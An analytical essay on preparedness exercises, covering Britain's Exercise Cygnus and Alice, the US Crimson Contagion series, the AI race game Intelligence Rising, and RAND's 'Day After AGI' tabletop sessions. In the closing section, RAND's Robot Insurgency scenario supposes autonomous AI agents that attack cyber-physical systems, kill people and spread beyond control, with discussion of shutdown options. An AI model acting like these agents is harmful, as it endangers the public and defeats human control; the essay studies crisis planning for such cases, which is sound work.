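Public Health England, then the national public health agency, ran Cygnus for the Department of Health over three days. More than 950 people took part, according to the agency's *Exercise Cygnus Report*, which it finished in 2017 and the government published in 2020. They came from 13 UK government departments, the health services, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services. Participants worked at their usual desks where possible and communicated by telephone and email. Play centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

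The scenario began in the seventh week of a "swan flu" pandemic. The government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. Up to half the population would fall ill, and between 200,000 and 400,000 more people than usual would die. Elsewhere in the report the agency put the toll at about 450,000, assuming that 1.5% of the sick would die, which corresponds to 30 million cases in a population of 60 million.

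On the first day, demand for hospital care exceeded capacity, and participants turned to population-based triage, rationing treatment according to who was likely to benefit. They had no plan for explaining this to the public. NHS England announced that it was cancelling planned surgery, while Public Health England's north-west office announced that "The UK is well prepared for Swan Flu". The agency later showed some of the exercise's messages to a focus group, whose members thought such contradictions might lead people to suspect a cover-up.

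Local groups also planned from at least three sets of figures, although all came from the same data. The organisers told participants to expect staff absence of 30% to 35%, but health service representatives thought 40% possible and the Department for Work and Pensions used 50%. The health service intended to free beds by moving patients into social care. Local responders doubted that social care could take these patients, and could not count the available places because private companies ran so many. Hospitals did discharge large numbers of patients into care homes in the spring of 2020.

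Public Health England concluded that the command structure was sound but that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 lessons, which included drafting emergency legislation, finding out how the public would react, and working out how to expand health and social care quickly.

### What became of the 22 lessons

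The fullest account of the follow-up to Cygnus is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), by the inquiry's chair, Baroness Heather Hallett. In February 2017 a ministerial committee on civil emergencies discussed pandemic influenza and agreed that the government should consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that Britain could not cope. The committee never met again. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over in March, and its work plan left out all three ideas.

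| Task | Position in January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Draft emergency legislation | Complete |
| Plans for managing excess deaths | Partly complete |
| Plans to expand health and social care | Incomplete |
| Revision of the 2011 influenza strategy | Incomplete |
| Study of keeping non-essential workers at home | Never in the board's work plan |

By Hallett's count, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020. That October, a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) claimed that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* described actions on all 22 as "taken forward". These claims are compatible with Hallett's count, because a department can act on a recommendation without finishing the work. The count also gives every lesson equal weight,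 although writing a bill is much easier than finding thousands of care workers.

Officials often blamed the delays on Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, but it explains the later delay better than the earlier one. Yellowhammer took staff from pandemic work, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The work was already behind schedule by then. The board had been due to finish by early 2018, and in April of that year ministers asked for another twelve months. In August 2017, the head of the government's emergency planning secretariat had warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources.

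The board's existence may even have reduced the pressure to act. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry he had found it reassuring that a structure with resources was in place to do the work. Wales seems to have delayed some of its own preparations while it waited for the British board to update the 2011 strategy, which the board never did. Scotland did better, but 8 of the 22 recommendations were incomplete there too, including those to expand social care and to check that protective masks fitted the staff who would wear them.

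Few outsiders could press for faster progress. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. Private care home operators couldn't learn from it either, although the health service's plans depended on the care sector. The health service did some further exercising. A document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released describes Exercise Pica, held in September 2018 to examine general practice and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out.

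### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spent most of 2019 on its Crimson Contagion series. Two tabletop exercises and a seminar led up to a four-day exercise from 13 to 16 August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the participants included 12 states, 19 federal bodies, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health departments or regional coalitions, 87 hospitals, and more than 100 private health organisations. The White House's National Security Council also took part.

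In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu in China and fly home with it. The first American case appears in Chicago, and play starts 47 days later. By then forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die.

Federal plans put HHS in charge, but it could neither give orders to other departments nor pay them for their help. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could do both in a hurricane, using a disaster relief fund. To open that fund, the president has to make a declaration under the Stafford Act, whose definition of a major disaster does not explicitly mention pandemics. Participants were unsure which agency was leading, and HHS and FEMA both sent briefings to the White House. Illinois and Chicago asked to spend existing federal grants on the response. Officials agreed orally but not in writing, so neither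 could have used the money.

HHS also found that the country lacked the factories or raw materials for almost everything it would need, including vaccines, syringes and N95 masks, and that imports would not cover the shortfall. It recommended a $10 billion contingency fund to buy supplies as soon as a dangerous virus emerged.

HHS had very little time to act on these findings. Its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who directed the exercise, signed the final version's covering message on 9 December, the same month that doctors in Wuhan detected a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. HuffPost, relaying an investigation by *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. Nobody could have built mask factories in three months, so this inaction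 is weaker evidence of neglect than Britain's record over three years. But HHS had known about part of the problem for longer, since it designed the exercise series because its responses to the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika had shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies that FEMA did not lead. In September 2019, President Donald Trump ordered improvements in influenza vaccine production, but that was probably too soon after the exercise to be a result of it.

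The supply shortages and the confusion over leadership recurred in 2020, and FEMA took over coordination from HHS in mid-March. Participants had correctly identified the gap in the law, but they were too pessimistic about how quickly politicians would get around it to provide money. HHS reported that extra funds from Congress could take more than two months to arrive and that a nationwide emergency declaration was unlikely. But Trump signed an $8.3 billion emergency bill on 6 March 2020, eleven days after his administration asked for funds, and declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act a week later.

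### The assumption that the virus had already spread

Planners had good reason to rehearse influenza, which was at the top of Britain's register of civil risks, but their assumptions about it were a problem. Britain's 2011 strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of the sick would die. In a population of 67 million, that meant 33.5 million cases and 837,500 deaths. The strategy aimed to "cope with" up to 315,000 additional deaths in the first 15 weeks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the strategy had not adequately considered how to prevent them.

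This strategy divided a pandemic into detection, assessment, treatment, escalation and recovery, and Cygnus mainly tested treatment and escalation. The exercise started in week seven of the simulated pandemic, so participants could not have contained the first cases. The ministerial statement of October 2020 acknowledged that the exercise was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways of preventing widespread transmission.

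Because the exercises assumed influenza, the players also had medicines. The designers of Cygnus lowered the death rate from 2.5% to 1.5% to allow for antiviral drugs, which removed 40% of the deaths before anyone had made a decision. In Crimson Contagion, an existing class of antivirals worked against the virus, and a stockpiled vaccine could serve as a first dose. When COVID-19 arrived, there was no vaccine and no proven antiviral, so governments had to rely on testing, isolation and keeping people apart. Hallett found that no British exercise had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdown. Crimson Contagion came closer. It included social distancing, remote work and school closures, and participants were confused when states closed schools at different times. Its main findings list diagnostics among the supplies that might run short, but do not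 mention mass testing or contact tracing.

Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak, so the choice of disease was only part of the error. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak. They asked for a diagnostic test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health assigned none of the exercise's 12 actions to anyone. Officials never wrote the briefing or completed the planning for quarantine.

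British officials had therefore practised for a small coronavirus outbreak and an enormous influenza outbreak, but not for a large outbreak that they might still stop. Nobody in the department considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Officials might have asked this during an influenza game that started in week one, but might not have during a coronavirus game that started in week seven. RAND also had to choose a starting point when it later wrote a scenario about an AI-generated virus.

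This omission was less obvious at the time than it looks now. George Osborne, the chancellor until July 2016, told the inquiry that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for an entire population to stay at home for months, because nobody had thought it possible until China did it. That is a reasonable defence for the Treasury of his time, but it is less convincing for the officials who wrote the readiness board's plan in 2017, since ministers had asked them that February to consider a milder version of the same measure.

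### Measured effects on performance

No one can know how either country would have fared in 2020 without its exercise, but researchers have come closer to measuring an effect with smaller exercises. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss hospital pharmacies each went through two simulated disasters at least four months apart, a road accident and a terrorist attack, each with about fifty casualties. Assessors recorded whether staff took the expected actions, and the average share taken rose from 69% in the first simulation to 84% in the second. The time needed to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5.

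These improvements are large, but they were measured only from one exercise to the next. No comparison group of pharmacies skipped the first simulation, so staff might have improved anyway, or the second scenario might have been easier. Staff may also have improved more at exercises than at handling disasters. A more durable result was that three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans after the first simulation and the fourth improved its existing plan.

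*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* studied health services that had held exercises in the two months before a terrorist attack with mass casualties. The interval was so short that, as far as the researchers knew, no other major preparation took place in between. Staff who supplied blood to patients recalled that they had "ironed out a few very basic, easy to fix niggles" beforehand, and believed that this saved lives. The timing makes an effect plausible, but the evidence for this benefit is the responders' own testimony.

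Evidence about whole countries is weaker. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, a study of exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that countries which had exercised together believed this had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. Yet participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying important gaps, one of the main reasons for holding them. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* reports that there is too little research to know whether the usual ways of assessing exercises are effective.

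The hospital studies suggest one reason Cygnus achieved less. A pharmacist who sees that there is no disaster plan can write one. But the officials who saw that social care was short of places needed money, staff and the cooperation of private companies, and most of the people who could provide these had not taken part in the exercise.

### Bad exercises or neglected ones

The exercises themselves deserve much of the blame for Britain's poor preparation for testing and contact tracing. None of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was to build a mass testing system, so Britain could have acted on all of them and still had to build one from nothing in 2020. The lessons from Alice did suggest such a system, but for an outbreak of dozens of cases.

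Neglect better explains the failure in social care. Cygnus clearly showed the shortage of capacity, and officials had three years to work on it. Hallett found that exercises between 2003 and 2016 had repeatedly exposed the same problems, including testing, isolation, border controls and the capacity of hospitals and care homes. Another exercise would probably have produced the same list. Unlike the critics of the Vietnam games, who rejected the warnings, the government here accepted every recommendation.

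Some benefits were easy to overlook. After Cygnus, officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, and the ministerial statement of October 2020 said this gave the government proposals it could quickly adapt. PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*, written a week after the Coronavirus Bill passed the Commons, also traced that bill to the exercise. This is the clearest case of Cygnus changing what the government did in 2020. More broadly, two former ministers said Yellowhammer had left Britain better prepared by adding about 15,000 staff who could move to pandemic work. If they are right, the planning that interrupted the follow-up to Cygnus also made up for some of the damage. However, both men had served in the government that set those priorities.

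Hallett thinks Britain would have been "far better prepared" if officials had carried out the lessons of past exercises under closer ministerial supervision. This is plausible, especially if those lessons include the ones from Alice and from the exercises on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003. But better preparation would not have guaranteed better decisions. According to NEN's *COVID verdict*, she concluded in her second report, published in November 2025, that the UK's four governments often did "too little, too late", and that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what those governments had done and failed to do.

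Her first report recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering the initial outbreak and several later waves, with outside experts to challenge the planning. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that she also wanted each government to publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. In its June 2025 progress update, the UK Government (2025) marked a related recommendation to publish regular reports on preparedness as closed, but not the recommendations to hold exercises and publish their lessons.

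## Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build AI

Intelligence Rising begins years before its crisis, which the players may cause themselves, whereas Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of its pandemic, when the players could no longer prevent it. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies from the two countries, and they develop AI over several years of game time. The game's designers, who also run it, report that the teams nearly always race. But their rules reward speed, so the racing may be weak evidence of how real companies and governments would behave.

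### From free play to a technology tree

Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk first tried a role-play about AI strategy in July 2017, with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He spent the next two years developing it with James Fox, a computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies AI forecasting. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes over 30 events, most of them free-form games in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. The three asked players to be realistic but not too cautious, and to make about one action in ten something they thought only 10% likely. One game in Cambridge, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a mostly contented public, and an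 AGI whose safety was unknown.

The free-form games covered a lot of ground but were hard to compare, so in 2019 the designers built a version for eight players with fixed roles. The United States and China each had a president and a defence chief. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Tencent, a Chinese internet company, each had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. An online version followed in 2020, with formal conditions for a team to win and for everyone to lose. Some games included Microsoft or Baidu.

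The structured game's main addition was a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. In the online version, one branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either AGI, meaning here a single system that pursues goals, or a broad range of separate AI services.

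Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. Each turn, it may take two policy actions, described in its own words, and it divides its research capacity among projects. It can keep either kind of move secret. Some advances bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can use actions to reduce. Dice and scores settle part of each turn and the facilitator's judgement the rest, so the game falls between rigid and free-form.

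### A turn, worked through

An invented example shows how these rules fit together. In the second turn, which covers two years, global stability, a score out of ten that starts at 7, has fallen to 6. Alphabet has five units of research capacity. The teams negotiate first. The American president asks Alphabet for help with cyber defence, and Alphabet wants lighter regulation in return. The Chinese government and Tencent sit together and plan as one team. Everyone then commits to their moves without seeing the others'.

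Alphabet puts three units into the next level of language research and two into safety research. The facilitator rolls one die per unit. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. The language project has a 42% chance of success. Its dice show 2, 6 and 3, so Alphabet reaches the next level. The safety project has a 31% chance and fails. China has secretly ordered its hackers to copy Alphabet's research. The facilitator rolls a die for each side and adds that side's cyber power. China gets 3 + 4 = 7 and Alphabet gets 4 + 2 = 6, so China obtains the research, and only the Chinese team finds out.

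The facilitator then announces the state of the world. Alphabet's new system is replacing call-centre workers, which raises a concern about unemployment. The American team used one action on visas for AI researchers and the other on the president's re-election, so nobody dealt with the concern, and stability drops to 5. American elections take place every second turn, so the facilitator rolls a die, factors in the unemployment, and announces that the president has lost. In the next turn, a new president inherits any promises made to Alphabet. Alphabet wrongly believes that it alone is in the lead.

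If Alphabet had put all five units into language research, its chance of reaching the next level would have been 60% instead of 42%. Under rules like these, a company that invests in safety slows itself down, and its players can see by how much.

### How a game ends

Most games build towards the deployment of radically transformative AI. The facilitator almost always asks the deploying team whether it would rather wait, and a die roll determines whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and one unsafe system spoils the ending for everybody. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one system, 49% with two and 34% with three. A game can also end earlier if one team gains overwhelming cyber power, though this is uncommon. Players have fought wars late in the game and, in a few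 games, used nuclear weapons.

In many games of Intelligence Rising, humanity's survival comes down to a dice roll. The designers find this unacceptable, but they wrote the rule that requires it. Even teams that have agreed to slow down and verify one another's systems usually still have to roll. The roll is a reasonable way to represent doubt about whether safety methods will work, but the game provides no evidence about how large the danger is.

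### Forty-three games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. The game's designers released it as a preprint in 2024, and the peer-reviewed version (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues) appeared in 2025. The researchers asked what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviour recurred, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' views.

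The evidence was what Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher remembered, supported by some records. Facilitators had filled in a form after 17 of the games and written a report for the client after about a quarter of them. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a digest of his own forms. The three men then listed their answers separately and grouped them in a session Saeri led. Most of the results are therefore described in phrases such as "most games" or "quite a few games", without counts.

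Companies almost always began to race when their research was public. They poached one another's researchers, put most of their capacity into new capabilities and left safety until the end. No team let an imminent safety concern delay its deployment of radically transformative AI, even though many of the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. In some games, players paused before reaching that level of AI. The facilitators think these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, but suspect they were less realistic.

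Governments usually raced by funding companies or buying their services. In a large minority of games they competed directly, typically after nationalising a company. A team that was behind often attacked the leader before the leader could deploy its AI. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, which slowed American companies but did not stop them.

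The Chinese government and its company generally acted as a single team. American companies bargained more with their government, for instance by agreeing to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources. They also did research without its knowledge more often. Almost every game had at least one team that championed safety, but this did not guarantee a good ending. The best endings followed years of building trust and a treaty with strict verification. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and one of the teams often broke it.

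### Patterns that the rules helped to produce

Some of these findings follow closely from the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that governments fall behind the companies and react to problems instead of anticipating them, but they also explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Governments get two policy actions per turn, so one that is also trying to win an election and monitor a rival can do little to regulate. More informatively, players kept reacting late even after seeing the same thing happen several times in one game.

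The contrast between the United States and China has a similar problem. Facilitators saw the Chinese team as more consistent and at least as careful about safety. But the rules put only the American team through elections, and facilitators made it pass extra checks before it could nationalise a company. Most players were American or European, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders. The facilitators nevertheless became more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states. The games are a poor reason for that change of mind, because they mostly showed how Western students and professionals imagine the Chinese government would act.

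The game's procedure may also be part of the reason teams break treaties. After the teams sign, the facilitator may ask each one in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat, so even a team that had not thought of cheating has to consider it. Fewer teams might cheat if they had to think of it themselves and use one of their two policy actions to do it.

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. The same three men designed the game, ran it, supplied the recollections and wrote the article. They describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They regularly exchanged lessons between games, so their reflections are not independent. The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people in Europe and North America. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, and concern about AI risk is widespread in that movement. The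 game also has no start-up team, although start-ups were producing many of the leading AI systems by 2024.

### Players' judgement or rules that reward speed

The game's history offers some evidence that players do not race only to win. Avin and colleagues reported in 2019 that in almost all games players put all the resources they could into ever more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. The game did not yet have formal victory conditions, so they cannot have caused this behavior. But the finding came from a small number of games, and the game already included a technology tree. Players who see a chart of locked technologies and have research units to use may simply start unlocking them.

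Role-play may also be a good guide to what real people would do. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, in which people who acted out a conflict with one another predicted its real outcome much better than people who tried to imagine it alone. That supports using teams with opposing interests, but it is less clear that the finding applies to a laboratory chief facing a technology nobody has built. Avin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, in which people made different forecasts from the same data depending on their assigned role. The organisers of Intelligence Rising ask players, in a briefing called *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, to act as their character might. A player who believes chief executives are reckless will therefore race, whatever he or she would personally do.

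A simple calculation shows how much the scoring could matter. Suppose a team can deploy now with a 50% chance that its system is safe, or wait one turn and raise that chance to 80%. If it waits, a rival may deploy first, with a 50% chance of safety. The first deployment ends the game. A team scores 1 for deploying a safe system, and the designer has to set the scores for the other outcomes.

| Score if a rival deploys safely | Score if anyone's system is unsafe | Waiting is better if the rival's chance of deploying is below |
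|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 55% |
| 0 | −1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 71% |

In the first row, deploying now is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.8 multiplied by the chance that the rival does not deploy, so waiting is better only if the rival's chance of deploying is below 37.5%. A player who thinks the rival is as likely to deploy as not should deploy at once under the first scoring and wait under the other three, even though the player's view of the rival and of the technology is the same in every row.

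In Intelligence Rising, everyone can lose together, but a competitive player may feel that this is no worse than being beaten. An agreement that the winner will respect other states' independence makes coming second less bad, as in the second row. The facilitators came to think that such an agreement was often necessary for a good outcome, and the calculation gives a possible reason. The agreement would have to be believable, because a team that expects the winner to break its promise faces the same situation as in the first row.

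The last turn adds pressure. A team that waits any longer will never deploy, and no team has to worry about how the others will respond afterwards. Real companies have no agreed final day. Several of the behaviours that most alarmed the facilitators, such as hasty treaties, defections and attacks on the leader, came late in the game.

The game's designers also made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players consider that AI might advance sooner than they expected and partly to keep the political world recognisable. They later found that the pace had been surprisingly accurate up to 2024. That helps to justify the technology tree, but it doesn't show that players' decisions are realistic. A company with two years to consider a decision may behave differently from a team that has to make it in part of an afternoon.

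Organisers could separate the effects of the rules from those of players' judgement by randomly assigning groups to versions of the game that differ in one respect. In one version, only the first team to deploy would win, while in another, every team would score well if any system proved safe. A second experiment could compare games with a fixed last turn to games in which a die roll after each turn decides whether play continues. Facilitators would need a common script, and someone who did not know the hypothesis should record how much each company spent on safety and whether it deployed when offered the chance to wait. Before play, each participant could privately predict what the real company would do.

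If teams still raced when speed earned them nothing, the cause would probably be their beliefs about the people they were playing, or the appeal of the technology tree. If they mostly stopped, the existing results would be better evidence about the scoring than about AI companies. Suppose teams deployed early in 9 of 10 games under the first scoring and 5 of 10 under the second. If the scoring made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. With 18 of 20 and 10 of 20, the probability would be below 1%. The designers' 43 games would have been enough for such a test if they had run half of them under the second scoring.

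### Players, readers and newer versions

AI companies commissioned or hosted four of the 43 games, so some players probably came close to portraying their own employers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report those four games separately, so readers cannot tell whether employees of AI companies played their industry as more cautious than outsiders did. Nobody delayed deployment over safety in any of the 43 games. Think tanks, insurers, universities and student societies were among the other groups that arranged games. The researchers' list has no category for government bodies, although much of their advice is for governments, including a recommendation to start exploring the nationalisation of AI companies early.

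The facilitators believe the game can greatly change what players think. They saw people become more willing to discuss transformative AI as a real possibility, and more aware that good intentions could fail when other teams wanted something else. Players often started with privacy, disinformation and bias and ended with catastrophic risks. They particularly resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The researchers describe these as impressions from conversations during and just after play, and planned a separate study with surveys and interviews.

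Such changes would not necessarily mean that players had learned something true. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and the technology tree leads every group towards them. RAND's 1995 network-attack exercises also left people more alarmed after an afternoon of scripted disasters. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising write that running the game greatly increased their own concern about a military conflict over AI. They had seen many such conflicts in the game, but they had written its rules and often decided its outcomes.

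The designers have kept changing the game. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" that draws on newer research about how governments might regulate advanced AI, and they left games with this feature out of the study. In 2024 the game passed to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity. CSER's page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game. Players have also made their own versions. *agi development role playing game*, a post by a former player on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an adaptation with five rounds of three years each, in which every group has secret goals.

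The policy tree is the most useful of these changes for finding out why teams race. In the older game, players had a chart of attractive next steps for research, but they had to think up policies themselves, even when tired. The facilitators complained that government teams lacked ideas. If government teams act earlier once they have a similar chart for policy, that would suggest they were slow partly because of how the older game presented their choices. It wouldn't prove this, because players' knowledge of AI also grew over those years.

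## RAND's exercises on AI crises since 2025

RAND's exercises on advanced AI last two hours and start when something has already gone wrong, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising spend an afternoon building the technology that endangers them. Participants usually play the Principals Committee and must recommend a response to, for example, a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. RAND calls the series "Day After AGI" and runs it on a platform called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, who works on the series, reported in autumn 2025 that RAND had held 52 sessions with nine scenarios. They took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

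The sessions are good at showing what officials would not know in a crisis, and some of those gaps recur across very different scenarios. They are much weaker evidence about which responses would work, because the story unfolds the same way whatever participants recommend.

### Why RAND rehearses crises

Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so hard to predict in detail, that the American government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through responses to crises and incidents. Officials can still write contingency plans without knowing whether they will need them. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* also includes preparing for contingencies, such as loss of control, among the government's tasks.

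RAND's expectation fits the record on pandemics. In 2020 the American government approved emergency funds for COVID-19 within two weeks, whereas British officials had still not finished acting on many of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus after three years. But RAND's participants went on to propose backup systems for finance, food and health care, and some wanted manufacturers to build physical shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines. Both proposals would take money, legislation and years of work before anything went wrong, and RAND doesn't expect policymakers to act that early.

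An agreed contact in Beijing or a draft statement to the public would cost far less. If RAND is right about how governments behave, cheap measures like these are the most likely to be ready in time. Smith and colleagues name three priorities but do not sort the proposals by cost.

### Two hours and two turns

A session needs 10 to 16 participants, who don't have to prepare. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Participants represent the interests of their assigned office without imitating anyone who has held it. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on intelligence reports and news about the crisis and answers their questions. They then discuss what the government should try to achieve, consider courses of action proposed by their fictional staffs, and make recommendations to the president. In the second turn, they receive another briefing, usually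 about a worsening crisis, and discuss it. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first recommendations. Some sessions add backcasting, which was a fixed step in RAND's exercises of the 1990s.

RAND generally sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead. Participants assume that politics and technology have changed little, except as specified in the scenario. This keeps the briefing short but leaves out any preparations that governments and companies might make in the meantime.

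A notetaker records what RAND calls key issues (the judgments that the discussion depended on) and the capabilities and playbooks that participants wanted. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from every run of a scenario and write the after-action report.

In all four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, participants doubted that the government could shut down a large number of robots, vehicles and control systems during a cyberattack. The analysts turned this doubt into the key issue of what options exist for shutting down particular systems instead of all of them. From the same discussions they derived a capability, carrying out targeted shutdowns with the companies that build and run the machines, and a playbook for disconnecting vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic effects on residents. Because a single doubt produced an entry in all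 three lists, the report's seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks represent fewer than 19 separate ideas.

Notetakers also record capabilities that a discussion only implied. This is reasonable, since people in a hurry may voice a worry without turning it into a proposal, but some of the recommendations are therefore the analysts' inferences. The headings also affect the results, because a notetaker looking for capabilities and playbooks will find them in every session, while a participant who thinks existing arrangements would suffice adds little to any list.

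RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 sessions. The researchers used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. A stricter check would be to have two people sort the same notes separately and report how often they agreed.

### A fixed second turn

In its first reports, from 2025, RAND described "exercises" with "participants", while in some of its 2026 reports it described "games" with "players". Both are tabletop exercises because RAND writes the second turn in advance, and Smith and colleagues also call them that.

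The difference matters in Robot Insurgency. Suppose a committee decides in the first turn that China is behind the cyberattack and recommends sending forces towards Taiwan. A week later in the story, it learns that AI agents were responsible. In a wargame, a Chinese team or a referee would have reacted to the mobilisation, and the second turn might have opened with two navies facing each other as well as a runaway AI. In Robot Insurgency, the participants discuss their mistake but do not have to deal with its consequences. The agents would also have spread even if the committee had isolated exactly the right data centres.

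RAND's format also has no opponent. It puts one group in one room, whereas Schelling required a game to have separate decision centres. The same RAND centre has developed other games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how national leaders behave as countries develop and adopt AGI. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes another game, Breakwater, about when the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to slow it down.

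A fixed story takes little effort to repeat and, as in the 1990s, makes it easier to compare the advice of different groups. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs of Robot Insurgency, which made comparison slightly harder. Girven also hopes the sessions will show how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up, but the format cannot measure quality because good and bad advice lead to the same second turn.

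### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The committee meets after a huge cyberattack on what RAND calls cyber-physical systems, meaning computer-controlled machines and infrastructure. Self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems have malfunctioned across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

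Participants in every run argued about the culprit, and in particular about whether China was involved, because their other recommendations depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's part in the response |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Assemble a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
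| AI agents acting alone | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

China's role makes these responses incompatible. A government cannot rush forces to the Taiwan Strait and expect Beijing to work closely with it on closing infected networks. It may lose the partner it most needs if it mobilises against China and China is not the attacker. If China is the attacker, cooperating gives Beijing time and perhaps information about American defences.

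Participants therefore also looked for what they called no-regret responses, actions that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They proposed strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

An invented calculation shows why a divided committee might agree on such measures. It leaves out the terrorists and gives each outcome a loss.

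| Response | Loss if China attacked | Loss if AI agents acted alone | Expected loss if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Cooperate with China | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Only strengthen and isolate networks | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With these numbers, working only on the networks is the best choice if the probability that China attacked is between 25% and 87.5%. Committee members could therefore disagree widely about who was responsible and still support that choice.

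The calculation also shows that two of the participants' priorities are partial substitutes, since good general defences make fast attribution less valuable. If the government could only mobilise or cooperate, its lowest expected loss would be 40. Knowing the attacker would reduce this to 20, because the government would always choose the right response. Once the network measures are available, the lowest expected loss without attribution is 30, and knowing the attacker reduces it by only 10. The exercises produced no estimates of the losses, and with other figures the network measures might never be the best choice.

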